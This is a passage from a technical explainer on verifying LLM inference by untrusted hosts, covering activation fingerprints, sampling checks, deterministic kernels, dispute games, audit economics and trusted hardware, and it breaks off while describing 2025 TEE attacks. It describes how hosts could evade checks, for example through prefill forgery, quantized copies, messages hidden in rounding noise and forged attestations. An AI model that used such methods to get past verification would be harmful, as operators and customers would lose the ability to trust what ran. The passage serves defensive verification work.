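1. Every 32 tokens, the host takes the last layer's activations and selects the 128 largest in magnitude, noting the position and value of each.
2. The host finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points. Two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and 128 determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. The host does this in whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number (the *modulus*), so encoding adds no rounding errors.
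3. It sends the coefficients, at two bytes each, and the modulus. This comes to 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of what the full activations would need. Sending the points themselves would take six bytes each.
4. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, selects its own 128 largest activations at the same token, and evaluates the host's polynomial at their positions.
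5. The verifier compares each pair of values. A computer stores such a number as an *exponent*, which gives its rough size, and a *mantissa*, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it also fails if the mantissas differ by more than 10 units on average or if the median difference exceeds 8.

The method uses large activations because rounding affects them least. A small activation often results from two large numbers nearly cancelling, so a tiny error in either can change it completely. Across 2,000 requests, the exponents of the 128 largest activations matched in 99.5% of cases, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096.

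Ong and colleagues generated answers on one type of graphics card and checked them on another, using Nvidia's A100 data-center card and its 4090 gaming card. Honest results had at most 20 mismatched exponents. When they varied the software for *attention*, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, the maximum was 28. Substituting another model produced at least 125 mismatches. Hidden instructions were also easy to detect. Even a short one telling the model to praise tacos produced at least 67.

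The paper reports 100% accuracy, but the researchers chose the thresholds partly from the errors in these same tests. The results therefore show a wide gap between honest runs and crude substitutions, but don't establish an error rate for new hardware. The evidence is also weaker for quantization, the easiest way to cheat. The precision test distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, but hosts are more likely to go from 16 bits to 8, where Ong and colleagues found only a small margin. *DiFR* found that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds failed to catch quantization, although the same fingerprints revealed 4-bit copies within a few tokens when the threshold suited the model. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that TOPLOC also misses changes that barely affect the last layer, such as noise in early layers or a swapped name or adjective in the prompt.

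A more basic weakness is that the fingerprint shows only that the requested model can process the text, not that it wrote it. A host could write the answer with a small model, run the large one over it in a single pass (prefill) and send genuine activations, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge. *DiFR* replies that this would save the host nothing, since it would still have to run the correct model. But by the paper's own estimate, prefill is three to five times as efficient as generation, so running the large model would cost the host a fifth to a third of what it costs an honest one, plus the expense of running the small model. Forging the fingerprint, like checking it, takes little compute because it needs only a single pass, so a verifier must also check how the host chose its tokens. The validators in *INTELLECT-2* did this separately.

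### DiFR: sharing the random numbers

Token-DiFR, the first of two methods in *DiFR*, checks the host's choice of token. If the customer sets the random seed, the verifier can reproduce the host's random numbers and work out which token the host should have picked.

Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. They draw the random numbers from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win as often as the model's probabilities require. If ℓ(i) is the model's score for token i, g(i) the random number and T the temperature, the total is ℓ(i) + T × g(i). Token-DiFR measures how far the host's token falls short of the verifier's winner:

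gap = [ℓ(winner) + T × g(winner)] − [ℓ(host's token) + T × g(host's token)]

Suppose the temperature is 1, "blue" has a score of 5.0 and a random number of 0.1, and "green" has a score of 4.2 and a random number of 1.2. Adding each pair gives totals of 5.1 and 5.4, so the verifier expects "green". The gap is zero if the host returned "green" and 0.3 if it returned "blue". Rounding normally changes the winner only when two totals are almost equal, so an honest host rarely produces a gap, and the gaps it does produce are mostly small. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier always continues from the host's token, so it can still compare the rest of the answer after a mismatch caused by rounding.

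A single gap is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from runs on trusted machines. The paper measures success by *AUC*, the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered host scores higher than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The middle column refers to the *KV cache*, where the host stores intermediate results for earlier tokens.

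| Tokens checked | Weights cut to 4 bits | KV cache cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Token-DiFR needs hundreds of tokens to detect even a 4-bit copy because a lightly altered model usually produces the same token as the original. But it is more sensitive than the tests that use text alone. The rank test of Zhu and colleagues could hardly detect 8-bit copies, while Token-DiFR found them within a few thousand tokens. It is also harder to evade. When the researchers adjusted an altered model's temperature so that its tokens looked as probable on average as the original's, a test based on average probability did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

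Activation-DiFR, the second method, compares activations, as TOPLOC does, but compresses them differently. The host and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of activations to a few numbers. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so activations that are close together stay close after compression. Two tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy with an AUC above 0.999, and the host sent 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC needed for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, the method does not check what generated the text, so the paper recommends combining it with Token-DiFR for critical uses.

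Token-DiFR requires a host to accept seeds and disclose its sampling rule, except with greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers. Anyone with the weights can therefore use greedy decoding to test a public service without the host's help. In November 2025, the researchers tested five services offering Llama 3.1 8B in this way. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit original, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit copy it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. Such spot checks can find honest mistakes, but a dishonest host could pass them by running the right model only for customers who ask for greedy decoding.

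### SVIP: training a small network to recognize the model

TOPLOC and DiFR require every verifier to run the full model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li et al., 2024) shifts most of that work to a platform that prepares the check once for all its users. The platform trains two small networks. The host runs the first on the large model's activations for the prompt and sends the output, about 4 kilobytes, to the user. The user runs the second on that output to predict a label, then compares the prediction with the label calculated from the prompt. The platform trained both networks only on activations from the requested model, so the prediction should be wrong if the host ran a different model.

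In the simplest version, a host could skip the model and search for numbers that produced the right label, which worked 99.9% of the time. The platform therefore gives each user a secret that also determines the label. A host that sees enough requests under one secret can still train a small adapter to imitate the large model's activations. For Llama 2 13B, about 400 requests were enough to make this a serious risk. The platform has to change secrets regularly and retrain the networks after roughly 80 to 120 million requests, which takes less than an hour and a half on one graphics card.

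SVIP wrongly rejected an honest host on 3.0 to 4.4% of requests, depending on the model, and accepted a dishonest one on at most 2.4%. The paper calls the first error a "false negative" and the second a "false positive"; readers of *DiFR* would expect the reverse. If both rates stay below 5%, errors are independent, and a dishonest host cheats on every request, judging a host on 30 requests reduces the chance of each error to less than 1 in 100,000. Checking one request takes the user less than a hundredth of a second.

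These rates come from fairly easy cases, in which models with at most seven billion weights replaced ones with 13 to 70 billion, so they don't show how well SVIP would detect a quantized copy. The returned numbers describe the prompt rather than the answer, so they cannot by themselves show which model wrote the reply. The user must also trust the platform to train the networks properly and keep the secrets. Sun and colleagues compare the platform's role to that of a certificate authority, an institution whose cost and power led Szabo to distrust trusted third parties.

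### False alarms and missed cheating

Each of these methods needs a cut-off between acceptable and suspicious differences. With a strict cut-off, honest hosts with unusual hardware fail the check, while a loose one lets dishonest hosts save resources in ways that change the results too little to be caught. TOPLOC's limit of 38 mismatches works well for crude substitutions because honest runs had at most 28 and the mildest hidden prompt caused 67. When the ranges for honest and dishonest hosts overlap, moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

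The honest range widens as a network accepts more kinds of machine. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, *DiFR* combined honest runs from A100 cards and the newer H200, and Token-DiFR then could not reliably detect the small change in temperature shown in the table. When host and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. *DiFR* left one common software library out of its honest group because honest runs with that library differed from the reference about as much as runs with an 8-bit KV cache. The measurement could not show whether this difference was acceptable variation or a fault.

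If each check wrongly flags an honest host 1% of the time, an honest host that goes through 100 independent checks has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A network therefore shouldn't penalize a host for a single failed check. Ong and colleagues warn that customers could also cause failures deliberately by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors.

A tolerance is a greater problem if the host may be hiding more than cost-cutting. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers rival states that have agreed to limit AI development and inspect each other's machines. A state could hide messages in the variation that inspectors accept as rounding noise, or use altered software to run undeclared work. Statistical tests can limit how much the state hides but cannot rule out that it is hiding something.

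### Making the computation repeat exactly

The alternative is to remove the variation, so that every honest run gives the same bits. The verifier then needs no cut-off, because any difference proves that the host departed from the agreed computation. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which all hosts use one type of graphics card and verifiers compare results byte by byte. One honest verifier is then enough to expose a false answer.

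The usual way to achieve this is with *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. These kernels are slower, by an amount that depends heavily on the software. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and the SGLang developers cut the loss to about 34%. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of up to 74% on much larger models with vLLM, another widely used serving program. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single customer's request for repeatable output forced the whole batch, including other customers' requests, onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that kernels written for its own models have minimal overhead. The loss seems to depend more on how much engineering a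 developer puts into a particular model and chip than on repeatability itself.

Zhao and colleagues reduce the slowdown by keeping the fast standard kernels and always giving them a batch of the same size, filling the empty places with dummy entries. Generating one token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with their method. The method loses its speed advantage when most places are empty, so it suits a busy data center better than a home computer with an occasional customer.

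Even software with a "deterministic" mode may not allow a fast exact check. The fast check uses prefill, but the host used decoding, and the two can add numbers in different orders. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared token scores from prefill and decoding at 384 positions in the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched at every position, but the fourth matched at only three. For Gemma 3 4B, no configuration matched at more than half the positions. Their own program, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, including tests of batching and stored prompts, and they proved that its design preserves the match under stated assumptions. It decoded faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than ordinary vLLM or SGLang. The guarantee covers a single graphics card of a fixed type, so it does not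 extend to models that need several.

The main obstacle for a network of strangers is that they use different types of graphics card. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* gets identical results from three generations of Nvidia card by avoiding the specialized units that round differently and using only operations that follow a published standard. This covers the model's large matrix multiplications but not attention or several smaller steps. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) goes further by replacing rounded numbers with whole numbers, so a language model gives identical scores on two different families of processor. The paper does not claim to match the speed of ordinary software.

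Cankaya argues that hosts may not have to change their software. In his experiments, ordinary serving programs gave identical bits whenever the type of card, the software versions, the numerical format and the batch size were the same. The exception was one set of kernels for quantized models, which added numbers in whatever order they arrived. A host would only need to record these settings, and only the batch size changes constantly. The verifier does not need to own the same card, because Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia cards on an ordinary processor. However, the bits also depend on whether the host used prefill or decoding, so a verifier running ordinary software would have to repeat the decoding steps and lose the speed of a single prefill pass.

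For now, a permissionless network must choose between exact checks and a wide range of hosts. It can require one type of card, which excludes many potential hosts, or accept any card and tolerate differences in the results. It could also sort hosts into groups with identical equipment, but then each group needs its own verifiers.

### What the verifier must know

All these methods require somebody to have the weights, though with SVIP only the platform needs them, not the user. The other methods also require the verifier to read the prompt and the answer, so a customer who asks a stranger to check a host reveals the conversation to both. Alves and colleagues try to avoid this by encrypting the records and repeating the computation inside protected hardware, which means relying on that hardware instead.

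Customers of closed models can't meet these requirements because they don't have the weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that they also lack the sampling seed and often can't see the full text the model processed, because the company hides its system prompt and the model's reasoning. The company can use these methods to monitor its own servers. *DiFR* mentions a fault at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Routine recomputation might have caught it sooner.

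## Disputes, random audits and forfeited deposits

Customers who rent a stranger's machine because the model is too large for their own cannot check an answer by recomputing it. They can ask other hosts to recompute it, but those hosts are also strangers and may skip the work or collude with the first host. Some designs narrow the dispute to a computation small enough for the customer to repeat. Others are meant to make cheating cost more than it saves.

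### Settling a dispute by repeating one step

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from cryptography called *refereed delegation*. The customer gives the same job to two hosts and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee, who may be the customer, looks for the first step at which both hosts started from the same numbers and ended with different ones.

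1. Each host sends hashes of its intermediate results at regular intervals, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
2. The hosts repeat the stretch of work before that point and send hashes at shorter intervals, until the disagreement lies within a single training or inference step.
3. Each host sends a hash for every operation in that step, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee again finds the first pair that differs.
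4. If the hosts disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can decide from the model's published structure and the hashes that both hosts have already accepted. If they disagree only about the output, the referee repeats that one operation.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If at least one host is honest, the referee is certain to accept the right answer. This also holds for more than two hosts, who can settle their disputes in pairs. If every host cheats and their answers differ, the referee rejects all but one and accepts the remaining host's wrong answer. If they all return the same wrong answer, no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues add that hosts who rent from the same data center may share a fault without conspiring.

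The search works only if honest hosts produce identical bits, so the researchers wrote a library, RepOps, that makes different graphics cards add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, inference on a Llama model with one billion weights took 58% longer than with standard software on an A100 card with 40 gigabytes of memory, and 218% longer on a smaller T4. A model with eight billion weights took 98% longer on an A100 with more memory. Because two hosts do the work, that model needs about four times the computing of one ordinary run, even if nobody cheats. The tests used a single card and 32-bit numbers, so a host that normally uses 16-bit numbers would slow down more.

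### Letting answers stand unless someone objects

Running everything twice is wasteful if most hosts are honest. Under *optimistic verification*, an answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a fixed period. In EigenAI, the service described by Alves and colleagues, the host publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer with a signed receipt. Anyone may then ask a few randomly chosen verifiers to repeat the run, which carries no penalty, or file a full challenge. For a full challenge, the network draws a committee at random, with better odds for verifiers with larger deposits. Each member repeats the run and votes on whether the output matches the host's byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds vote that it does, the host forfeits collateral, which the challenger and the committee share, and the committee's majority answer replaces the host's.

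Repeatable computation added far less overhead here than in Verde because every host had the same type of card. On Nvidia's H100, it slowed the service by 1.8%, and 10,000 test runs produced matching hashes. Results from an A100 never matched those from an H100.

One honest verifier can detect a false answer, but the committee rules on the dispute. Alves and colleagues assume that honest parties hold at least two thirds of the deposits. However, a randomly drawn committee can easily have a larger share of dishonest members than the whole network. Under their voting rule, a group with just over a third of the seats could make an honest host forfeit its collateral. Alves and colleagues expect depositors, as a last resort, to agree on a split in the ledger that reverses a corrupt verdict.

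Suppose a false answer earns the host G, a successful challenge costs it S, and someone challenges with probability π. Cheating loses money on average if (1 − π)G is less than πS, so π must exceed G/(G + S). With collateral of 99 times the gain, any chance of a challenge above 1% is enough. Alves and colleagues do not estimate π, which depends on whether anybody bothers to check.

### Paying verifiers who rarely find anything

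If hosts never cheated, verifiers would lose money by checking them and would stop, which would make cheating profitable again. Researchers call this the *verifier's dilemma*. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) gives an example in which running the model costs 1 unit, the host earns 1.2 and forfeits 150 if a verifier catches it cheating, and the verifier gains 100 for catching it. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior once the host cheats on about 1 in 101 answers and the verifier checks about 1 in 151. Almost all the false answers then go unnoticed. A customer with 50 requests a day would receive a false answer roughly every two days.

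Their proposal takes the decision to check away from the verifier. After the first host has answered, the system draws a second host with probability p and has it run the same request. If the answers match, both receive the same payment R, so the second host earns its money whether or not anyone has cheated. If the answers differ, the other hosts vote on who was at fault, and that host forfeits S. A host that skips the computation saves its cost, C. If the host and its accomplices make up a share r of the network, the second host is independent with probability 1 − r, and a cheat that meets an independent host loses both R and S. Honesty therefore pays better if

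p × (1 − r) × (R + S) > C.

With the example's payments and accomplices making up 10% of the network, p only has to exceed 0.735%, so the network can repeat fewer than one answer in a hundred.

Zhang and Wang assume that two cheating hosts that have not conspired never return the same answer. This is doubtful, because their design gives both hosts the same random seed and makes the arithmetic repeatable. Two hosts that independently chose the same popular 4-bit copy of a model could return the same text and both be paid. If enough hosts used that copy, an honest host would appear to be cheating.

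*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) pays a small committee of verifiers and tests whether they did the work. It picks the host and the verifiers by a lottery whose fairness anyone can check. Each verifier runs the prompt and the answer through the model and publishes a commitment to the activations. After they have done so, a second random draw decides which activations the verifiers must reveal. A verifier that voted "correct" without running the model does not have them and forfeits part of its deposit. Requests to check an answer also look the same as requests to write one, so a machine cannot choose to work honestly on only one kind.

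If 30% of a network's verifiers collude, they will still hold a majority on a random committee of five about 16% of the time. VeriLLM therefore allows one appeal to a larger committee. In the paper's example, a host whose answer passes earns 6 units, and one whose answer fails loses 2. If the failed host appeals and wins, it receives the 6 units instead of losing 2, and if the appeal fails, it loses 10 in total. Appealing therefore leaves the host 8 units better or worse off than accepting the first result, so it is worthwhile only if the host expects more than a 50% chance of winning. If most verifiers in the network are honest, only an honest host can expect those odds.

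The smaller that majority is, the larger the second committee must be. If h is the share of verifiers who are honest and get the right result, a committee of more than ln(1/ξ) / [2(h − ½)²] members keeps the chance of a wrong verdict below ξ. For a 1% chance, the formula gives 37 verifiers if h is 75%, 231 if it is 60%, and about 23,000 if it is 51%. The scheme is therefore practical only when the honest majority is comfortable. It also protects honest hosts better than customers. A verifier may ask for a second committee, but the example sets no reward for doing so, and it is unclear who would challenge a wrong answer that a corrupt committee had accepted.

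### How often to audit

Lin and Zhang reduce the question to one inequality. They present BeeNet as an early example of their design, the Open Inference Market. In this design, a host's collateral consists mainly of its own earnings, which the system holds back for several days. After the host has delivered an answer and both sides have signed a receipt, a new public random number appears. A hash of the receipt and that number determines whether an auditor will repeat the job. Anyone can compute the hash, so the operator cannot secretly exempt hosts it favors, and the host cannot know which jobs will be audited when it answers them.

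Suppose a host gains g by cheating on one job. An audit takes place with probability p and recognizes the cheating with probability d. The host then loses its deposit B and all its unpaid earnings E. The expected loss is p × d × (B + E), so cheating does not pay if

p × d × (B + E) ≥ g.

In Lin and Zhang's example, the system holds earnings for seven days, audits detect 90% of cheating and there is no deposit. They set g equal to the payment for one job, since a host that profits from honest work cannot save more than that by skipping it. A host with λ jobs a day has 7λ payments at stake, so p must be at least 1/(0.9 × 7λ). Multiplying by λ gives the number of audits a day, 1/(0.9 × 7), or about 0.16. This doesn't depend on the number of jobs, because a busier host also has more payments at stake. Lin and Zhang double the figure to 0.32 for safety.

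| Jobs per day | Payments at stake | Share of jobs audited | Audits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,400 | 1 in 630 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 0.32 |
| 20,000 | 140,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 0.32 |

The safety margin is necessary because a BeeNet host that serves one request at a time spends more on electricity than it earns. Faking a job would save the host about 1.4 times what the job pays.

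A new host has almost nothing at stake, so the system audits all of its first jobs by rerunning them and requires a deposit of about a ninth of one payment. It then audits less often as the host's unpaid earnings build up as collateral. The system reruns about 16 jobs before a host with 200 jobs a day reaches its full collateral, and about 26 for a host with 20,000 a day.

The same penalty also falls on honest hosts when an audit flags them by mistake. If this happens in a share f of audits, an honest host expects to lose p × f × E per job. Suppose hosts will stay only if this loss is at most a share ε of their pay, r. Then p cannot exceed εr/(fE). To deter cheating, p must be at least g/(dE). Both limits shrink in the same proportion as E grows, so E cancels when one compares them. Some audit rate satisfies both only if

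f/d ≤ ε/(g/r).

Holding earnings for longer therefore cannot make up for an inaccurate test. If hosts tolerate a loss of 1% and cheating gains them one full payment, a test that detects 90% of cheating can flag at most 0.9% of honest work if it is to deter cheating without driving honest hosts away. With a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the highest acceptable audit rate is nine times the lowest. With a false-flag rate of 1%, every audit rate either leaves cheating profitable or drives honest hosts away.

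Wang and colleagues report that the thresholds they chose for VeriLLM detected 99.85% of attacks and flagged 1.9% of honest runs. That false-positive rate would be too high under these conditions, but barely acceptable if cheating saved only half a payment. Requiring a second failed check before any penalty would cut the rate to about 0.04% if the errors were independent, but a host with an unusual graphics card would probably fail again for the same reason.

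### When a host loses only part of its deposit

EigenAI's collateral comes from *restaking*, in which people who have already locked up money to help secure the Ethereum blockchain pledge the same money to other services. Such services usually take only part of a host's deposit when the host fails an audit. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that a condition like Lin and Zhang's is then too weak, because every penalty shrinks the deposit and therefore the next penalty, while cheating saves the same amount each time.

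If the network audits a share c of answers and takes a share α of the remaining deposit for each failure, a host that always cheats has an expected (1 − cα)^t of its deposit left after t rounds. To deter it, the expected penalty at the start must be more than 1 + δcα/(1 − δ) times the saving from cheating, where δ is roughly the probability that the host stays in business for another day. With c at 1%, α at 20% and δ at 0.95, this factor is only 1.038, but it grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

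Shang and colleagues conclude that constant cheating would raise a host's profit by 1.5 to 8% at EigenAI, VeriLLM and a third service, Sertn. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. At the rates above, a deposit worth about 130 payments is enough to deter a host that saves a quarter of its pay by cheating, and the paper puts actual deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 payments. A host that started with 1,000 would have to fail ten audits before cheating became profitable. The weakness matters mainly for a network that keeps deposits near the minimum and lets repeat offenders keep operating.

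Taking the whole deposit removes the problem. In the paper's simulations, every cheating strategy then lost heavily, but an honest host would lose the whole deposit to a single false flag. Lin and Zhang's market also takes the whole deposit, so it depends heavily on accurate audits. Shang and colleagues suggest a compromise with more audits for hosts whose output looks suspicious, larger penalties for those with a bad record, and a delay before anyone can withdraw a deposit. In simulations with deliberately weak starting penalties, these measures cut the gains from the strongest cheating strategies by 31 to 54%. When the starting penalty was 30% of the deposit, the two strategies the researchers retested no longer made a profit.

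### Outside gains, false names and corrupt auditors

All these calculations assume that a host cheats to save on computing. If the host with 2,000 jobs a day gives answers 500 tokens long, its unpaid earnings for a week come to about $0.39 at BeeNet's rates. Losing that much is enough to deter cheating to save electricity, but it would not deter someone who could win a $100 bet by falsifying one answer. With one job in 6,300 audited, deterring that person would take about $700,000 of collateral. Alves and colleagues propose EigenAI for settling prediction markets and running trading bots, where a single answer may be worth far more than $100. Such uses need either collateral that grows with the sums involved or a check on every important answer.

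Free identities cause a different problem in each design. In proof of sampling, they let one person control a larger share of the network. In Zhang and Wang's example, the necessary audit rate rises from 0.735% to 6.6% if one person controls 90% of the network, and no rate is high enough if they control more than about 99.3%. The example sets collateral at 150 times the cost of running the model once. A 500-token answer costs a BeeNet host at most about 0.004 cents in electricity, so at that ratio each extra name would need a deposit of less than a cent. EigenAI weights the draw by deposit, so splitting one deposit among many names gains nothing, but the participants with the largest deposits then have the most influence over verdicts. In Lin and Zhang's market, a banned host can return at once under a new name, but it starts again with no unpaid earnings and is audited constantly. The network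 pays for those audits every time a host returns.

Collusion is harder to account for. Lin and Zhang assume that auditors never collude with hosts. If half of them did, audits would detect 45% of cheating instead of 90%, which would use up the whole safety margin. Auditors could also flag a competitor's honest work, and doing so in 1% of audits would push the false-flag rate over the limit. Random selection makes collusion harder, and several independent auditors could check each other, but Shang and colleagues list collusion among their unsolved problems.

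A smart contract can collect a forfeited deposit automatically, but only after someone has supplied a verdict, and using the ledger costs money. Wang and colleagues put the ledger fees for one VeriLLM task at $0.0032, on a network chosen for its low fees. A 500-token answer costs a BeeNet customer about $0.00004, so recording every check on the ledger would cost some 80 times as much as the answer. Verde's referee could in principle be a smart contract too, but Ethereum has no built-in support for the rounded decimal numbers that models use, and Arun and colleagues leave that problem for later.

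BeeNet has the simplest arrangement because its operator runs the audits and controls the payments. Lin and Zhang's analysis depends on how often those audits catch a cheat and how often they flag an honest host, but their small trial could not establish either rate.

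## Relying on protected hardware

Audits and deposits do little to keep a customer's prompt secret. An ordinary host must hold the prompt and the answer in its machine's memory to run the model. Anyone with enough control over that machine can read both, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a chip designed to shield code and data from the machine's owner. If it works, the host can't read the prompt or swap the model.

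### One request, step by step

The main program runs on the processor and the model runs on the graphics card, so both need protection. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create a *confidential virtual machine*, a separate software-based computer. The processor encrypts its memory with keys the host never holds. Nvidia's recent data-center cards, from the H100 onward, have a matching mode. Cai and colleagues built a service of this kind for *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. A request to such a service goes roughly as follows.

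1. The host starts the virtual machine, and the processor hashes the core of the operating system and its settings as they load. This is *measured boot*. A small program loaded at this stage checks the disk, which holds everything else. The resulting hash is the *measurement*.
2. The virtual machine checks that the graphics card is genuine and in its protected mode, then opens an encrypted link to it.
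3. The inference program loads the weights and compares their hash with the expected one. It also creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
4. The user's software sends a random number. The processor returns an *attestation*, a signed statement that contains the measurement, the program's public key and the random number, which stops the host from replaying an old statement. The manufacturer's certificate vouches for the chip's signing key.
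5. The user's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one that the published code should produce, and confirms that this code accepts only the right weights.
6. The user's software sends the prompt through a channel encrypted with the program's key. The program decrypts it inside the TEE, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

Nobody has to rerun the model to check its output, so it doesn't matter that different graphics cards round numbers differently. The weights can also stay private. A customer of a closed model can't know what the hash of its weights should be, but can check that the hash stays the same, and so that the same file is used under that model's name every time.

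In real services, someone other than the user often does the checking. In Cocoon, a network built on the TON blockchain, the customer's software checks a forwarding server called a proxy, and the proxy checks the machine that runs the model. Both compare measurements with a list on the blockchain, and Cocoon's documentation says they do this once per connection, not for every request. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a *keyserver* that gives decryption keys only to software whose attestation it accepts. Whoever runs the keyserver decides which software to trust, though Anthropic is also considering keyservers run by outside parties.

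### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody used a genuine chip's key to sign a particular measurement. If the key has never left the chip, software with that measurement started inside a protected area. The user needs further evidence to establish anything else.

A measurement is only a hash, so it doesn't show whether the software is safe. To judge that, the user needs the source code and a *reproducible build*, which means that compiling the code always gives the same file and therefore the same hash. Chutes, a network that runs models on independent suppliers' machines, acknowledges in *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* that without such inspection a TEE claim is still a "trust us" claim. Chutes has published its code but is still working on reproducible builds.

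The measurement may also leave things out. Cocoon doesn't measure the model's name or download location and relies on its list of approved weight hashes to catch a wrong model. If a program read its system prompt or temperature from an unmeasured file, the host could change the answers without affecting the weights or the signature. Attestation also doesn't force a host to answer promptly, or at all. Cocoon handles slow machines with reputation scores.

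The signature also doesn't show who has the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which builds a blockchain using TEEs, gives Google's confidential virtual machines as an example. Google publishes their start-up software, so the engineer could run it in a basement, and the attestation would look exactly like one from a Google data center. Microsoft's version includes a certificate showing that the machine is in its Azure cloud, but customers can't confirm that the Microsoft software underneath matches its published source code.

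### What the protection costs

Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an H100 with and without a TEE.

| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, no TEE | Tokens per second, TEE | Delay before first token, no TEE | Delay before first token, TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 99 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| 64 | 971 | 943 | 68 ms | 79 ms |

The TEE cut throughput by 15.4% when handling a single request but by only 2.9% when handling 64 at once. It also increased the delay before the first token, by 9% for a single request and 16% for 64. Providers charge by the token and usually serve many customers at once, so the 2.9% loss matters most to them.

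Asad and Grunseid's measurements on Nvidia's newer B200 help explain the pattern. Protection barely affected the arithmetic, but every command from the processor to the card took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test with vLLM, each decoding step needed about 185 commands, so protection added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. That extra time is roughly fixed, so a server that produces tokens for more customers in each step loses a smaller share of its output.

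The slowdown depends heavily on the software. An unmodified version of SGLang lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on a small model because it could no longer copy each token back from the card while starting the next computation. Patched software lost less than 1% on one card, though with a larger model, and about 1.5 to 3% on four to eight cards. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which would benefit from low figures. They did not measure the time needed for attestation and start-up.

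For an open network, the hardware restriction may matter more than the lost speed. COCOON requires hosts to have a processor with Intel TDX and an H100 or later card. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that the chip makers' attestation does not cover consumer cards. The owner of a gaming computer therefore can't take part.

### Services that offer attested inference

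Apple's Private Cloud Compute (announced in 2024) and WhatsApp's Private Processing (announced in 2025) are company-run services based on attestation. Anthropic's 2025 design was a research sketch, and the company said it was too soon to predict what features might result.

Cocoon, an open network, went live on November 30, 2025, according to HODL FM's *Cocoon, a decentralized AI compute network*. Anyone with suitable hardware can be a host, but the Cocoon team still runs the proxies and controls the list of approved software and models. The team plans to open up both, but until then it could turn away a user or remove a model.

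Chutes' *Secure, Private, and Isolated Compute* reports that 10 of the network's 18 models ran in TEEs on November 8, 2026. A protected machine can unlock its disk and start serving only after a validator checks its Intel and Nvidia attestations. The machine runs only software signed by Chutes, so Chutes decides what its hosts may run. Users can request the attestation evidence, but Chutes warns that a program may be able to read the evidence without having verified its signatures.

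The network's privacy claims vary. Chutes' *End-to-end encrypted AI inference with post-quantum cryptography* says that neither Chutes nor the hosting provider can read a prompt because the "cryptographic design makes it impossible." Chutes' *Private AI inference* says only that this encryption is an option for eligible TEE machines, not the default for all requests. Both claims depend on the TEE keeping data secret.

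### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated TEEs using cheap equipment and physical access to the machine. Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a custom module that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven. It extracted sensitive information from servers protected by AMD's SEV and by SGX, an older Intel technology. WireTap, which cost under $1,000, obtained a signing key from an SGX machine, which let the researchers forge attestations that Intel's verification software accepted.

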